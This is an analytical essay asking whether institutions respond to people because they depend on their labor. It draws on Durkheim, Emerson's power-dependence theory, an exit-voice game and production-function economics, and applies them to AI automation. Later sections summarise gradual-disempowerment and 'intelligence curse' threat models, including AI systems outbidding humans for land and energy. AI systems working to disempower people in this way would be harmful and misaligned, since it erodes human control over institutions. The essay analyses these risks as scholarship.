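# Whether being needed for work is what keeps institutions responsive to people

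## What it means for people to be needed

Governments and firms depend on people to do the work, pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and buy goods, and until recently only humans could do most of this. That dependence may explain much of how institutions treat people. For example, a ruler who lives on farmers' taxes has a reason to keep the farmers alive and farming. The question has become pressing because several writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to take over most of these roles, and they fear that institutions will then stop responding to what people want.

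Responsiveness is how much an institution's actions change with what the people under it want or need. A group's indispensability is the degree to which an institution would fail at its own aims without what the group supplies. The question is how much responsiveness depends on indispensability.

One answer is that institutions respond to people because they would fail without their work, so they will become less responsive as machines take over. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that dependence at work creates moral ties between people who do different jobs and rely on one another. Other scholars give most of the credit to votes, law and the threat of revolt, which people can have whether or not anyone needs their labor. If bargaining strength is what matters, a generous income for people without work is only as safe as the goodwill of whoever pays it. If Durkheim was right,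 people could have a perfectly safe income and still lack the moral ties that work creates. If votes and law matter most, the priority is to protect them.

### Strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that being needed for work is the main thing that keeps institutions responsive to people, so most of that responsiveness would disappear if people were no longer needed. The weak form is that being needed is one of several things that keep institutions responsive.

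Writers move between the strong and weak forms of this claim. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state the strong form in *Gradual Disempowerment* when they write that societal systems have stayed in line with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". But they also describe two ways in which people keep these systems in line: deliberate steering, through voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thought. This is closer to the weak form, although they suspect that reliance matters more than steering. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, takes the strong form and predicts that governments relying on taxes from AI capital will lose their incentive to meet citizens' needs.

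Being needed is not sufficient to make institutions responsive to people, whether or not it is necessary. Plantations could not run without enslaved workers, but owners used force to keep them working. Being needed can help people only where they can withhold what they supply.

Whether being needed is necessary for responsiveness is much harder to settle. The evidence against would be a population that an institution served well for a long time without needing it. Retired people are a disputable example. Many states pay pensions to citizens who will never work again, but retired people vote and have children who work, and most workers expect to retire. A defender of the strong form can therefore answer that governments look after the old for the sake of the people they still need. A better test would be a whole citizenry that the state could do without, and the closest real case is probably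 a state that depends on oil revenue.

The weak form would be doubtful if responsiveness did not change as dependence rose and fell while votes, courts and the risk of revolt stayed the same. Such clean comparisons are rare. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that states extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers and educated workers. If they are right, votes may themselves be a product of that need, so showing that votes matter more than work today does not refute the strong form. Refuting it would require showing that votes remain effective after the need has gone.

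### What institutions draw from people, and what people hold anyway

Kulveit and colleagues list labor, taxes and military service as the three things states have taken from citizens. Two other needs belong with these: states need officials to apply the law and carry out orders, and firms need customers.

These contributions are linked. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put consumer spending at about 70% of US GDP and pay for labor at about 60%. Most consumers have money to spend because they work, so an economy that stopped needing labor would also lose much of its income tax and, unless someone replaced the lost wages, many of its customers. A state's need for soldiers is easier to separate from its need for officials, since it could automate its tax offices and still rely on human troops.

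People also have votes, legal rights, property and the capacity to revolt, whether or not they are needed. A shareholder, for example, collects dividends without working. Formal power is influence held by legal right, including votes, office and property. Revolt lies outside formal power, and its effectiveness depends partly on people being needed. Rebels generally do better when soldiers hesitate to shoot, which can happen only if the state still uses human soldiers.

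Accountability is people's ability to make an institution answer for its acts and to penalize it, for instance by voting a government out or taking it to court. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something or cause harm. An institution can be responsive to people who have neither. A king who builds clinics because he pities the sick is responsive to them, but they cannot make him keep the clinics open, and his successor may close them. Being needed affects leverage most directly, but it gives leverage only to people with a credible exit, meaning that they could leave or stop cooperating, and would if ignored. Enslaved workers were indispensable but had little leverage because they had almost no exit.

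### Replaceable alone, indispensable together

An employer may be able to replace any one worker but unable to operate if they all leave. Much of the argument about AI depends on which of these facts a writer has in mind.

There is good evidence that individual workers are hard to replace. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to compare about 34,000 small firms in which a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms that had no death that year. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, whereas they would not have changed if firms could hire a perfect substitute at no cost. The gains went mainly to people in the dead worker's occupation and were larger where few people outside the firm had the skill. The researchers estimate from this pattern that replacing a worker costs between 65% and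 278% of that worker's annual salary, whereas surveys of employers usually put hiring and training costs at about one month's pay.

So individual workers are less interchangeable than employers' own accounts suggest, which gives them some leverage, though it is limited. A firm that lost one machinist could look for another, at a price, because other machinists were still in the labor market. The study provides no evidence about what happens when nobody is left to hire.

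In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Restrepo considers whether people are needed collectively. Restrepo writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", but that in a future where computers can do all economically valuable work, "we would not be missed". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also means people collectively when he argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for "the population as a whole".

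Even a workforce that no employer could do without can win nothing if its members cannot act together. Each person who stops work loses pay at once, and risks that others will carry on and that the employer will fill the gap.

### Why wages do not measure collective indispensability

In a competitive market, a wage reflects what an employer would lose by having slightly less labor. The loss from having no labor at all can be very different, so the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, can be a misleading measure of how much an economy needs them.

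In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production in the United States. Each has sales of about 3% of GDP. If Walmart closed, shoppers could go to other stores, but very little would work without electricity.

The two differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for another. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in the price of labor relative to machines leads firms to raise the ratio of machines to labor by 2%. With an elasticity of zero, they cannot swap at all. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) used this measure in *What if?* to estimate what Germany would lose if Russian energy stopped arriving. In a simple version of their model, energy has a weight of 4% in production. A 10% cut in energy then reduces output by 0.4% if the elasticity is 1, and by 10%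 if it is zero.

The same kind of formula, a constant-elasticity production function, works for labor. Suppose an economy makes its output Y from machines K and labor L, with equal weights, and call the elasticity σ:

Y = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At an elasticity of 0.5 this reduces to Y = 2KL/(K + L). At an elasticity of 2 it becomes Y = (½√K + ½√L)². With one unit of machines and one of labor, both formulas give an output of 1, and labor earns half of all income. If every worker leaves, so that L is zero, output falls to zero in the first formula but only to a quarter in the second, because the machines can still produce without workers. The labor share alone therefore does not show how much output would be lost without workers.

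| Machines | Elasticity | Labor's share of income | Output lost if 1% of labor withdraws | If half withdraws | If all withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5% | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.5% | 27% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 99% | 1.0% | 50% | 100% |
| 100 | 2 | 9% | 0.1% | 5% | 17% |

If 1% of labor is withdrawn, labor's share of income predicts the loss of output almost perfectly. It underestimates the loss when many people leave together, which is the case that matters for collective leverage. As long as returns diminish and each input earns what its last unit adds, losing all labor reduces output by at least labor's share of income, and usually by more.

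The lower half of the table has one unit of labor working beside 100 units of machines. If the elasticity is 0.5, labor becomes the bottleneck. Output can never exceed 2, however many machines are added, and nearly all income goes to workers. If the elasticity is 2, labor's share drops to about 9%, and a complete walkout would cut output by about 17%, down from 75%. Yet the wage rises more than fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.75 units of output, so good pay doesn't prove that people are still needed. Restrepo reaches a similar result with a different model, in which total wages end up higher than they were before the machines could do everything, while the labor share falls toward zero. In that model, computing power and human work add together in the long run, so in that special case labor's share does equal the fraction of output that would be lost without it.

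A practical way to tell the cases apart is to watch how an input's share of income changes when the input becomes scarce. NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* treats this change as a key statistic for large shocks. In the example with one unit of machines, if half the workers leave, the remaining workers' share of income rises from 50% to 67% at the lower elasticity and falls to 41% at the higher one.

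Past evidence suggests that real economies resemble the first case, where production stops if everyone leaves. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, or 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two questionable choices of method. Both numbers are below 1, which puts the economies in those studies in the first case and fits Restrepo's remark about collapse. But the estimates predate recent AI, and applying them to a complete withdrawal of labor is a leap. Bachmann and colleagues warn that elasticities are very hard to pin down for changes this large.

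They also stress that substitution gets easier with time. In the research they review, the elasticity of energy demand averages about 0.22 within a year and 0.58 after that. If the same pattern holds for labor, people are hardest to do without in the first weeks after they stop work, before employers have rearranged production. A general strike would affect employers during those weeks. Automation spread over ten years could remove just as much labor, but employers would have a substitute at every step.

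## The case that institutions respond to people because they need them

An employer who could replace a worker with a machine has an advantage over that worker even before buying the machine. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) stated the general rule that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. Power here means how much resistance from B A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls the more easily B can get it elsewhere, after allowing for any drawbacks of the alternative.

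Dependence usually runs both ways, so a firm and its workers each have power over the other. Each side's power equals the other side's dependence on it. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. When their power is equal, neither side dominates, but each may still be able to make the other do a great deal.

Emerson illustrates the rule with children. A and B are each other's only playmates, so they take turns. Then C moves into the neighborhood and makes friends with A but not with B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now has someone else to play with, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B. A machine that can do a worker's job gives the employer the same kind of alternative. Automation may also widen the imbalance by making the worker more dependent, since someone who lives on a state payment and has no prospect of another job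 has no other source of income.

The weaker side can want less, find another supplier, or make itself more valued, for instance by giving the stronger side status. The weaker parties can also unite so that the stronger one can't turn from one of them to another. Emerson's example is organized labor. But a union works by taking other workers off the market, and it can't do that to machines. Even a union of every worker would have no leverage over a firm that could run entirely without people. Keeping machines from employers would take a law, which is a different kind of power from withholding labor.

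### Leaving, protesting and submitting

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, work out when dependence leads a government to give way. They adapt the ideas of the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") as the two ways people react when an organization gets worse. Their version is a game between a government and a citizen, who can also stand for a group. Before play begins, the government has taken something worth 1 unit from the citizen, for example by raising a tax. The citizen moves first, and has three options:

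- She can leave. She gets E, the value of her best alternative, and the government keeps the 1 unit.
- She can submit, which Clark and colleagues call loyalty. She gets 0. The government keeps the 1 unit and also gets L, the value to it of a citizen who stays and cooperates.
- She can protest, at a cost of c. If the government returns the unit, she ends with 1 − c and the government with L. If it ignores her, she moves again. Leaving then gives her E − c and the government 1, while submitting gives her −c and the government 1 + L.

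Solving the game starts with the last move. A citizen the government has ignored will leave only if E is above zero. If the government expects her to leave, returning the unit is worth L to it and ignoring her is worth 1, so it returns the unit only if L is greater than 1. If it expects her to stay, ignoring her is worth 1 + L, which is always more than L. The government therefore returns the unit only to a citizen who has a credible exit and whose loyalty it values more than the unit it took. She protests only if she expects to succeed and 1 − c is at least what she would get by leaving at once.

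Suppose protesting lowers a citizen's payoff by 0.2. The table shows what happens at two values of L, for a citizen who can do fairly well by leaving (E = 0.3) and for one who would be worse off leaving than submitting (E = −0.3).

| L | E | Government's payoff if it returns the unit | Government's payoff if it ignores a protest | What the citizen does | Citizen ends with | Government ends with |
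|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | Protests and gets the unit back | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Leaves at once | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Submits | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Submits | 0 | 1.5 |

The top two rows illustrate the argument about automation. The citizen has the same alternative in both, and protest costs her the same, but the government values her cooperation at 0.5 instead of 1.5 and so no longer has a reason to give anything back. A machine that could do most kinds of work would probably lower E as well. Clark and colleagues note that skilled workers have better exits than unskilled ones because they can change careers more easily, but that advantage disappears if the machine can do the other careers too. Automation could then move people from the first row to the last.

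The government does best in the third row, where it badly wants the citizen's cooperation and she can't leave. Slavery and serfdom put people in this position. Clark and colleagues also place East Germany there. Its government relied on its citizens to keep the economy going, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to keep them in. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way out again. They protested in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Wall.

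East Germany is good evidence that people gain little from being needed when they can't leave. It is weaker evidence that the government had to give way in 1989 because it needed its people, since the Soviet Union also declined to use its troops to save the government.

Clark and colleagues show that when a government is unsure whether a protester would really leave, people who can't leave can benefit by protesting alongside people who can. With the payoffs above, the government should give way if it thinks the chance that a protester would leave is at least 1/L, which is one in three at L = 3 and two in three at L = 1.5. If L is below 1, it shouldn't give way even when it is certain the protester would leave. So as a government comes to need people less, bluffing gets harder and eventually stops working.

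### Power that leaves no trace

In a longer version of the game, the government also decides whether to take the unit, and a protest lowers the government's payoff as well as the citizen's. With the numbers in the top row, the government gets 1.5 if it leaves the citizen alone. If it takes the unit, she protests, it gives the unit back, and it ends with less than 1.5 because of the protest. So it leaves her alone in that row, and takes the unit in the other three.

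People whom a government needs, and who could leave, get what they want without protesting or threatening to go. A study that measured influence by counting protests or lobbying would miss most of theirs. This helps the view that governments respond to people because they need them, since it explains how workers could have a large influence that is hard to observe. But it also makes the view harder to refute, because a defender can credit any period of good treatment to an unspoken threat to leave.

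The game also predicts that a government will respond only to the people who meet both conditions. Clark and colleagues give the example of Mexico between 1876 and 1929, where governments preyed on the general population but looked after industries that used sophisticated technology and whose people had skills they could take elsewhere. They also argue that even a government that depended equally on owners and workers would tend to favor owners, because money moves more easily than people. They suggest this is one reason the United States rescued its banks faster than its carmakers in 2008, though the banks may also have been harder to do without.

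Clark and colleagues argue that governments came to respond to whole populations because economic development gave more people a credible exit. As economies moved from farming to manufacturing and services, more people held skills and money that they could move. In seventeenth-century England, for example, wool producers, merchants and financiers had wealth that the crown found hard to count and tax, so monarchs who needed money for wars had to start listening to them.

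That explains why a ruler would make concessions, but not why a ruler would set up a parliament that could enforce them. Clark and colleagues explain this as a problem of trust. A ruler who needs people's investment today may need it less tomorrow, and people who foresee this will hold their money back. Rulers can persuade people to invest now by accepting institutions that limit what rulers can do later.

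This account supports the view that votes are themselves a product of need, but it also gives a reason to expect votes to outlast that need. Representative institutions could reassure investors only if those institutions were likely to keep working after the ruler stopped needing the money. In line with this, Clark and colleagues expect oil revenue to make it harder for democracies to form, but not necessarily to harm established ones such as Norway's.

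### What counts as being needed

The strong form of the claim is about work, but the game is more general. Clark and colleagues include political support in L and count voting against the government as a kind of exit. A retired voter in a closely fought district may therefore matter a lot to a government without doing any work. Emerson's rule is just as broad, covering anything one party wants from another, from oil to emotional support.

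Both theories support the claim that institutions respond to people they depend on, but neither gives a reason to think that this dependence is mainly on labor. A defender of the strong form therefore has to show either that most of L comes from work and what work makes possible, such as taxes, or that the rest of L would fall once the work was gone.

### Can people with no way out still win?

Clark and colleagues set aside the problem of how people come to act together. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects that this leaves out the central part of politics. Schoppa agrees that people have power when they can leave easily, but argues that they can also have it when leaving is almost impossible, because people who can't escape a problem on their own have more reason to organize.

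Schoppa borrows an example from the political scientist Luis Medina, in which a dictator considers raising water fees fivefold. Nobody can live without water or easily find a cheaper supply, so the increase could provoke mass protest in a population that had been quiet. People who can't leave also tend to spend years among the same neighbors and coworkers, and these ties make it easier to organize. On this view, people have the least influence when only some of them can leave. If some parents can move their children out of a failing public school, the school loses its loudest critics, but too few leave to force it to improve.

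Protest can also help people by giving a ruler information. Even a greedy ruler loses if taxes are so high that farmers have to eat their seed corn. Schoppa cites Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers in agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to judge how much tax people could bear.

Schoppa's reply shows that the third row of the table is too bleak, since trapped people can sometimes win concessions by acting together. It gives less reason to think they can do so when the government doesn't need them. The ruler who consults a council about taxes, for example, needs people to produce a harvest to tax next year. Schoppa also accepts that, where a ruler has full information and no interests in common with the people, even an organized group must be able to threaten to withdraw its support or rebel. The evidence is thin, since Schoppa's curves relating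 responsiveness to the cost of leaving only illustrate the theory, and the article ends by calling for experiments and observational studies.

### People whom the powerful could do without

If being needed protects people, groups that a dominant power didn't need should have fared worse than groups it did need. *Class, Exploitation, and Economic Rents*, by the Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright, offers a way to distinguish the two. Wright defines exploitation by three conditions: one group gains from another's losses, it does so by shutting the other group out of a productive resource such as land, and this lets it take the fruits of the other group's labor. When only the first two hold, he calls the result "nonexploitative economic oppression". Exploiters therefore need the people they exploit, while oppressors who only want the land don't need the people living on it.

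Wright's main example is European settlement in North America and South Africa. Settlers in both places took land from indigenous people, but in South Africa they also relied on indigenous labor, first on farms and later in mines. In North America they generally didn't, and Wright argues that this is why they could respond to resistance with genocide. He points to the American saying that the only good Indian was a dead one. No slaveowner would have said that about slaves, because slaveowners' wealth depended on slaves' work.

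Wright adds that being exploited gives people some power, because they always keep some control over how hard they work. Employers and slaveowners have to pay for supervision and punishment, and workers can raise those costs. He attributes this power to the fact that "human beings are conscious agents, not robots". That difference matters more if employers can use robots instead of workers.

The comparison supports a limited claim. Black South Africans were indispensable to the mines, but they spent decades under apartheid without an equal vote. Being needed may have helped keep them alive, but it didn't make the state responsive to them. The settlers' choices may also have reflected population size as well as need, because Indigenous people remained a large majority in South Africa, while disease killed a great many Native Americans.

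In 1970, the sociologist Sidney Willhelm argued that automation would make Black Americans unneeded. In Wright's terms, they would go from being exploited to being people whom the white majority could exclude without losing much. The effect of economic need is hard to isolate in this case because the Voting Rights Act of 1965 had recently strengthened Black Americans' political position. Willhelm was also writing about a minority, which the people still needed for work could outvote. If AI replaced nearly everyone, most voters would be people who were no longer needed.

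### The argument applied to AI

The argument about AI has four steps:

1. Institutions give way to people when ignoring them would cost more than giving way.
2. Most of that cost comes from what people could withhold as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI will be able to supply most of those things instead.
4. Votes, law and the threat of revolt will not make up for the loss.

If all four steps are true, institutions will become much less responsive to people. Emerson's rule and the exit game support the first step. Writers on AI mostly assume the second without arguing for it, and their versions of the argument differ most in how they defend the fourth.

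Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's deliberate control over institutions would weaken as institutions came to rely on them less. People steer the economy by striking and by choosing what to buy, for example, but they need jobs to strike and money to boycott a product. The effects could also spread from one part of society to another. Firms that replace workers grow richer and can spend more on shaping laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. AI may also give states that no longer depend on their citizens' taxes new ways to influence what citizens believe, making it harder for citizens to act together.

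In this account, people can be harmed without anyone intending it. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they and their employers have less reason to invest in the skills it requires, so human workers become less useful even before AI takes over the work. People might keep getting richer even as their share of economic power shrinks. In a worse case, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities.

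Kulveit and colleagues argue that even states that seized property and committed genocide needed people, who therefore kept some influence, and that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly institutions treat people. Wright's comparison similarly suggests that need sets a minimum below which treatment can't fall for long.

The argument is weakest on timing, because the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose work and then political influence, takes time. Voters who saw it coming could tax AI firms heavily while they still had influence, leaving those firms less to spend on politics. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition will punish any firm or government that holds back, so their argument assumes that governments can't agree on limits. They also write that the importance of institutions' reliance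 on people is hard to recognize because "we have never seen its absence". The warning is fair, but it also applies to their own prediction, since nobody has seen how well votes and courts would work without that reliance.

Another version of the argument compares AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people, so it may neglect them. By analogy, an "intelligence curse" would affect states and companies that earned most of their income from AI. The argument starts from two reasons why the powerful care about ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or a credible threat of revolt.

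In this version of the argument, institutions also invest in people because they need their work. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more. Technology companies offer engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could leave for a rival. If AI did the work, neither kind of spending would bring a return. AI could weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil wealth does, because oil runs out and still takes some human labor to extract.

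Without the first reason to care about people, rulers would still have the second, the risk of revolt. For autocracies, the argument is that surveillance and autonomous drones would remove that reason too, by letting rulers detect and defeat almost any revolt. The claim about democracies is more modest, because strong democratic institutions could keep the wealth benefiting the public, as they have in Norway, though few countries have institutions that strong. The oil comparison leads to something like the strong form of the claim for autocracies and the weak form for democracies.

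Amodei thinks the economy's need for the population is democracy's ultimate safeguard. He also argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. An army of autonomous weapons would have no such limits. For democracies, he worries more about wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP in his day, and the same share would be about $600 billion now. Amodei puts Elon Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion and thinks AI could create fortunes well into the trillions. He fears that a few people that rich could effectively control government policy, while everyone else would have no economic leverage to resist.

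Amodei asserts that democracy depends on economic leverage without giving a historical case, and part of his own advice suggests otherwise. He wants progressive taxes to spread the gains from AI, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". That threat works only if people who have lost their economic leverage can still tax the rich. Amodei could answer that the taxes would pass early, while people still had leverage, and he does describe his proposals as ways to buy time. But the taxes would have to outlast that leverage, which they could do only if votes and courts still worked when nobody needed the voters' labor.

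## Durkheim's view that dependence at work creates moral ties

Dependence gives people leverage, but Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labor in Society* (1893) that it also creates a sense of duty. He thought that people who rely on each other's work come to feel that they owe each other something, and that their society owes something to the members it relies on. If he was right, people can get decent treatment without using that leverage.

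### Likeness and difference

Durkheim argues that people in societies with little specialization hold together because they are alike. They share beliefs, do much the same work and react with the same anger when someone breaks a rule. He calls this mechanical solidarity, comparing people to the molecules of a lifeless object, which move together because none can move on its own. When this solidarity is strongest, it leaves no room for individuality. Organic solidarity comes from people doing different work and depending on one another, as the organs of an animal do. It requires people to differ, so it can grow along with individual freedom.

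Solidarity can't be observed directly, so Durkheim studies law as a visible sign of it. He sorts laws by what happens to people who break them. Repressive law makes offenders suffer by taking away life, liberty, honor or money. It punishes offenses against strongly held common beliefs, so a society with a lot of it must depend heavily on people being alike. Restitutive law only puts things back as they were, for instance by making a seller refund a buyer. It includes most contract, family, commercial and administrative law, and sets the terms on which people with different functions cooperate. Durkheim therefore uses the amount of restitutive law to measure organic solidarity.

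Durkheim then compares legal codes from different periods. The Book of Exodus prescribed death for striking a parent. Athens punished the neglect of parents more lightly, and Rome left most family offenses to the father. In the France of Durkheim's time, adultery and bigamy were the only family matters still under criminal law, while civil and commercial law had grown far larger than criminal law. He concludes that the division of labor has become the main source of cohesion in modern societies.

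Durkheim also thinks that the ties created by specialization are harder to break, which brings his theory close to the idea of indispensability. A society of similar people can lose some of them without much disturbance, so it lets members leave and takes in strangers easily. For example, members of Native American clans could adopt captives taken in war. When people specialize, losing one part of the society damages the rest. Durkheim borrows an example from the English philosopher Herbert Spencer, who argued that if Middlesex lost contact with the surrounding districts, its businesses would stop within days for lack of materials.

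The example shows that specialized groups lose something when they separate, but it doesn't show that they feel any duty to each other. Durkheim needs his argument about contracts to show that they do.

### Why contracts rest on rules that no contract makes

Spencer described industrial society as a network of private bargains in which each person pursues their own interest and the state does little except stop people from harming one another. Durkheim replies that a society held together only by interest would be unstable, because interests change. For example, two traders who gain from dealing with each other may later gain from ruining each other.

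Bargains also can't work without contract law. The parties need each other, but each wants to get as much as possible for as little as possible, and the contract has to settle what each will owe as circumstances change. They can't foresee all those circumstances, and nobody could negotiate new terms for every purchase, journey and night at an inn. The law supplies terms that the parties never discussed, drawn from long experience of what usually works.

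Some of those terms bind people whether they like them or not. Under the French Civil Code, a seller couldn't escape responsibility if the seller's own actions caused the buyer to lose the property. A judge could give a debtor more time to pay, whatever the contract said. The code also bound the parties to whatever fairness, custom or law required in that kind of agreement. Professional custom added duties that no court enforced.

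Durkheim argues that these rules grow out of repeated cooperation. People who deal with each other regularly form habits, which then become obligations. They make concessions and get used to seeing themselves as parts of a whole. He writes that society, in turn, learns to see its members as "co-operators whom it cannot neglect and towards whom it owes duties".

That last claim bears most directly on responsiveness, and it has the least support. Durkheim's argument about contracts convincingly explains why trade needs shared rules, but a rule that makes sellers honor guarantees doesn't show that the state has a duty to look after the people it governs. Durkheim connects the two by assuming that a society that benefits from its members' work will recognize that it owes them something in return.

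### When divided work fails to bind people

Durkheim knew that the industry of his time was full of conflict. He attributed this to abnormal forms of the division of labor, and described three.

The anomic form takes its name from anomie, a state in which shared rules no longer regulate people's relations or desires. Durkheim developed the idea further in *Suicide* (1897). As markets grew, producers could no longer observe their customers and had to guess how much to make, which led to periodic crises. Factories replaced workshops so fast that employers and workers, who no longer lived near each other, hadn't had time to settle what each owed the other. Durkheim also blames anomie when workers repeat one movement all day without knowing what it is for. He thinks people who work closely together for long enough will normally develop the rules they need.

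The forced form has rules, but they keep people in positions that don't fit their abilities, most obviously in a caste system. Inherited wealth does the same less openly by closing some careers to the poor. It also makes contracts unfair, since a worker who must take any wage to live is bargaining with an employer who can wait. Durkheim's cure is to equalize the conditions in which people compete, so that the work they do depends only on their ability.

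He does not name the remaining form, in which each person has too little to do. His example is the imperial court of the late Roman Empire, where offices were extremely specialized but the result was still anarchy. He explains this by comparing people with frogs. A person who stops breathing is in serious trouble within a minute or two because the organs need oxygen constantly. A frog can go without breathing for a long time because its tissues need less oxygen and it takes some in through its skin. Its organs are less active, so they depend on each other less. In the same way, workers with little to do need each other only now and then, so their work becomes badly coordinated and they hardly feel that they depend on one another.

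Durkheim also remarks that in large-scale industry employers depend more on their workers, provided the workers act together, because a strike stops production and leaves capital earning nothing. This is one of the few places where he connects dependence with what workers could do by withholding labor.

In the full text, Durkheim describes this form in terms of how much each person does and how continuously others need that work, which makes it the best description of people whose roles have become dispensable. The sociologist Allison Hurst's abridged teaching edition, *Division of Labor, Book 3*, instead summarizes it as a problem of pointless or petty jobs, though pointless jobs may well be a symptom.

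The anomic form partly describes the situation of dispensable people, especially during rapid change, when nobody has decided what a firm owes the people it has stopped employing. But Durkheim expects the missing rules to grow out of continued cooperation, and people with no role have nobody to cooperate with. The forced form describes workers who accept any wage because a machine could replace them, but opening every position to talent wouldn't help them if no employer needed their talent. Their underlying problem is that others need little or nothing from them. If a firm could run for months without its staff, Durkheim's reasoning implies that its ties to them will loosen even if the rules are clear and fair.

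Durkheim's account isn't a perfect fit, because he was writing about badly run workplaces. His cure was for a sensible manager to abolish useless tasks and give everyone enough to do, which assumes there is enough to do. He thought it was exceptional for specialized workers to have too little to do, because the competition that drives people to specialize also drives them to work harder, and because specialists waste less time switching between tasks. With machines, production could become busier and more specialized while the people in it did less.

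### Occupational groups and democracy

By the second edition, in 1902, Durkheim had decided that contact alone would not produce the missing rules. In a new preface, he argues that a habit becomes an obligation only when a group with authority backs it. The state is too remote to do this for every trade. Unions and employers' associations existed, but they had no regular dealings with each other and no common authority. Durkheim compares employers and workers to two states of unequal power, whose agreements only reflect which side is stronger.

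Durkheim's remedy is a national occupational group for each industry. Employers and workers would separately elect representatives to a joint assembly, which would adapt general labor law to the industry's needs. The groups would also run schools, mutual aid and entertainment, and might eventually replace districts as the basic unit of political representation. Hawkins (1994) argues that Durkheim's thinking about these groups changed considerably during his life, so the 1893 text shouldn't be interpreted in light of the preface.

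Durkheim uses historical evidence to argue that such groups can create moral ties. Members of Roman craft associations worshipped, feasted and buried their dead together, and called one another brothers. Medieval guilds stopped masters from dismissing their servants on a whim. Some guilds also gave their heads formal power in town government. At Amiens, the guild heads named twelve aldermen, who named twelve more. The aldermen then proposed three candidates for mayor, and the guild heads chose one.

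Later Roman emperors made the associations part of the administration. The state needed the workers badly, and it forced them to stay in their trades through the very groups that might have protected them.

Occupational groups are a flawed remedy for people who are no longer needed, because someone without an occupation doesn't belong to such a group. Perhaps the groups could survive on their other activities. The Roman associations regulated work much less than the medieval guilds, and Durkheim thought people joined partly for the pleasure of company. But he also expected the groups to matter because work took up so much of modern life, and that reason would disappear along with the work.

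The groups also have a part in his theory of democracy, which he set out in lectures published after his death. He uses "the state" to mean the officials who carry out the work of government, according to the introduction to *Durkheim on Politics and the State* (1986). Their job is to think on society's behalf. In *Professional Ethics and Civic Morals*, Durkheim argues that a society is more democratic when its government deliberates about more of its life and communicates more closely with citizens. Officials learn what people feel and need, and people learn the reasons for what officials do. Durkheim didn't want representatives simply to carry out their voters' instructions, because the government would then add no thought of its own.

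Durkheim wanted occupational groups to stand between the state and the individual. He thought individual freedom would come from the groups keeping the state from oppressing people and the state keeping the groups from oppressing their own members.

This is mainly a theory of responsiveness. A government that listened carefully and explained itself well would meet most of Durkheim's definition even if citizens had trouble removing it. The balance between state and groups adds some accountability, but only if the groups are strong enough to resist the state. Durkheim says little about where that strength would come from. If it comes from their members' importance to the economy, that strength would fade as machines took over the work.

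### From moral ties to accountable institutions

Durkheim argues that dependence creates cohesion, and bargaining power plays almost no part in his argument. Emerson's rule concerns which side of a relationship needs the other more, whereas Durkheim mostly treats dependence as mutual and asks what people come to feel because of it. On his account, an employer and a worker who need each other will develop rules and a sense of obligation. His account includes no way for the worker to penalize an employer who ignores that obligation.

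Durkheim's theory requires a further premise to show that moral ties make institutions accountable. One possibility is that the people who run institutions take the morality of cooperation seriously enough to restrain themselves, but institutions would then be responsive only as long as that feeling lasted. The other is that some body has the authority and strength to enforce the rules against the stronger side. Durkheim proposes occupational groups for this role, but he doesn't explain why employers who benefit from the law of the strongest would agree to join one.

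The sociologist Alvin Gouldner addressed this gap in two essays. In *Reciprocity and Autonomy in Functional Theory* (1959), he pointed out that the parts of a social system don't all depend on one another equally, and that those that could survive on their own have less reason to fit in with the rest. Durkheim's comparison with a living body hides this, because a heart and a lung are about equally helpless alone, while a worker without savings is more helpless alone than an employer with machines.

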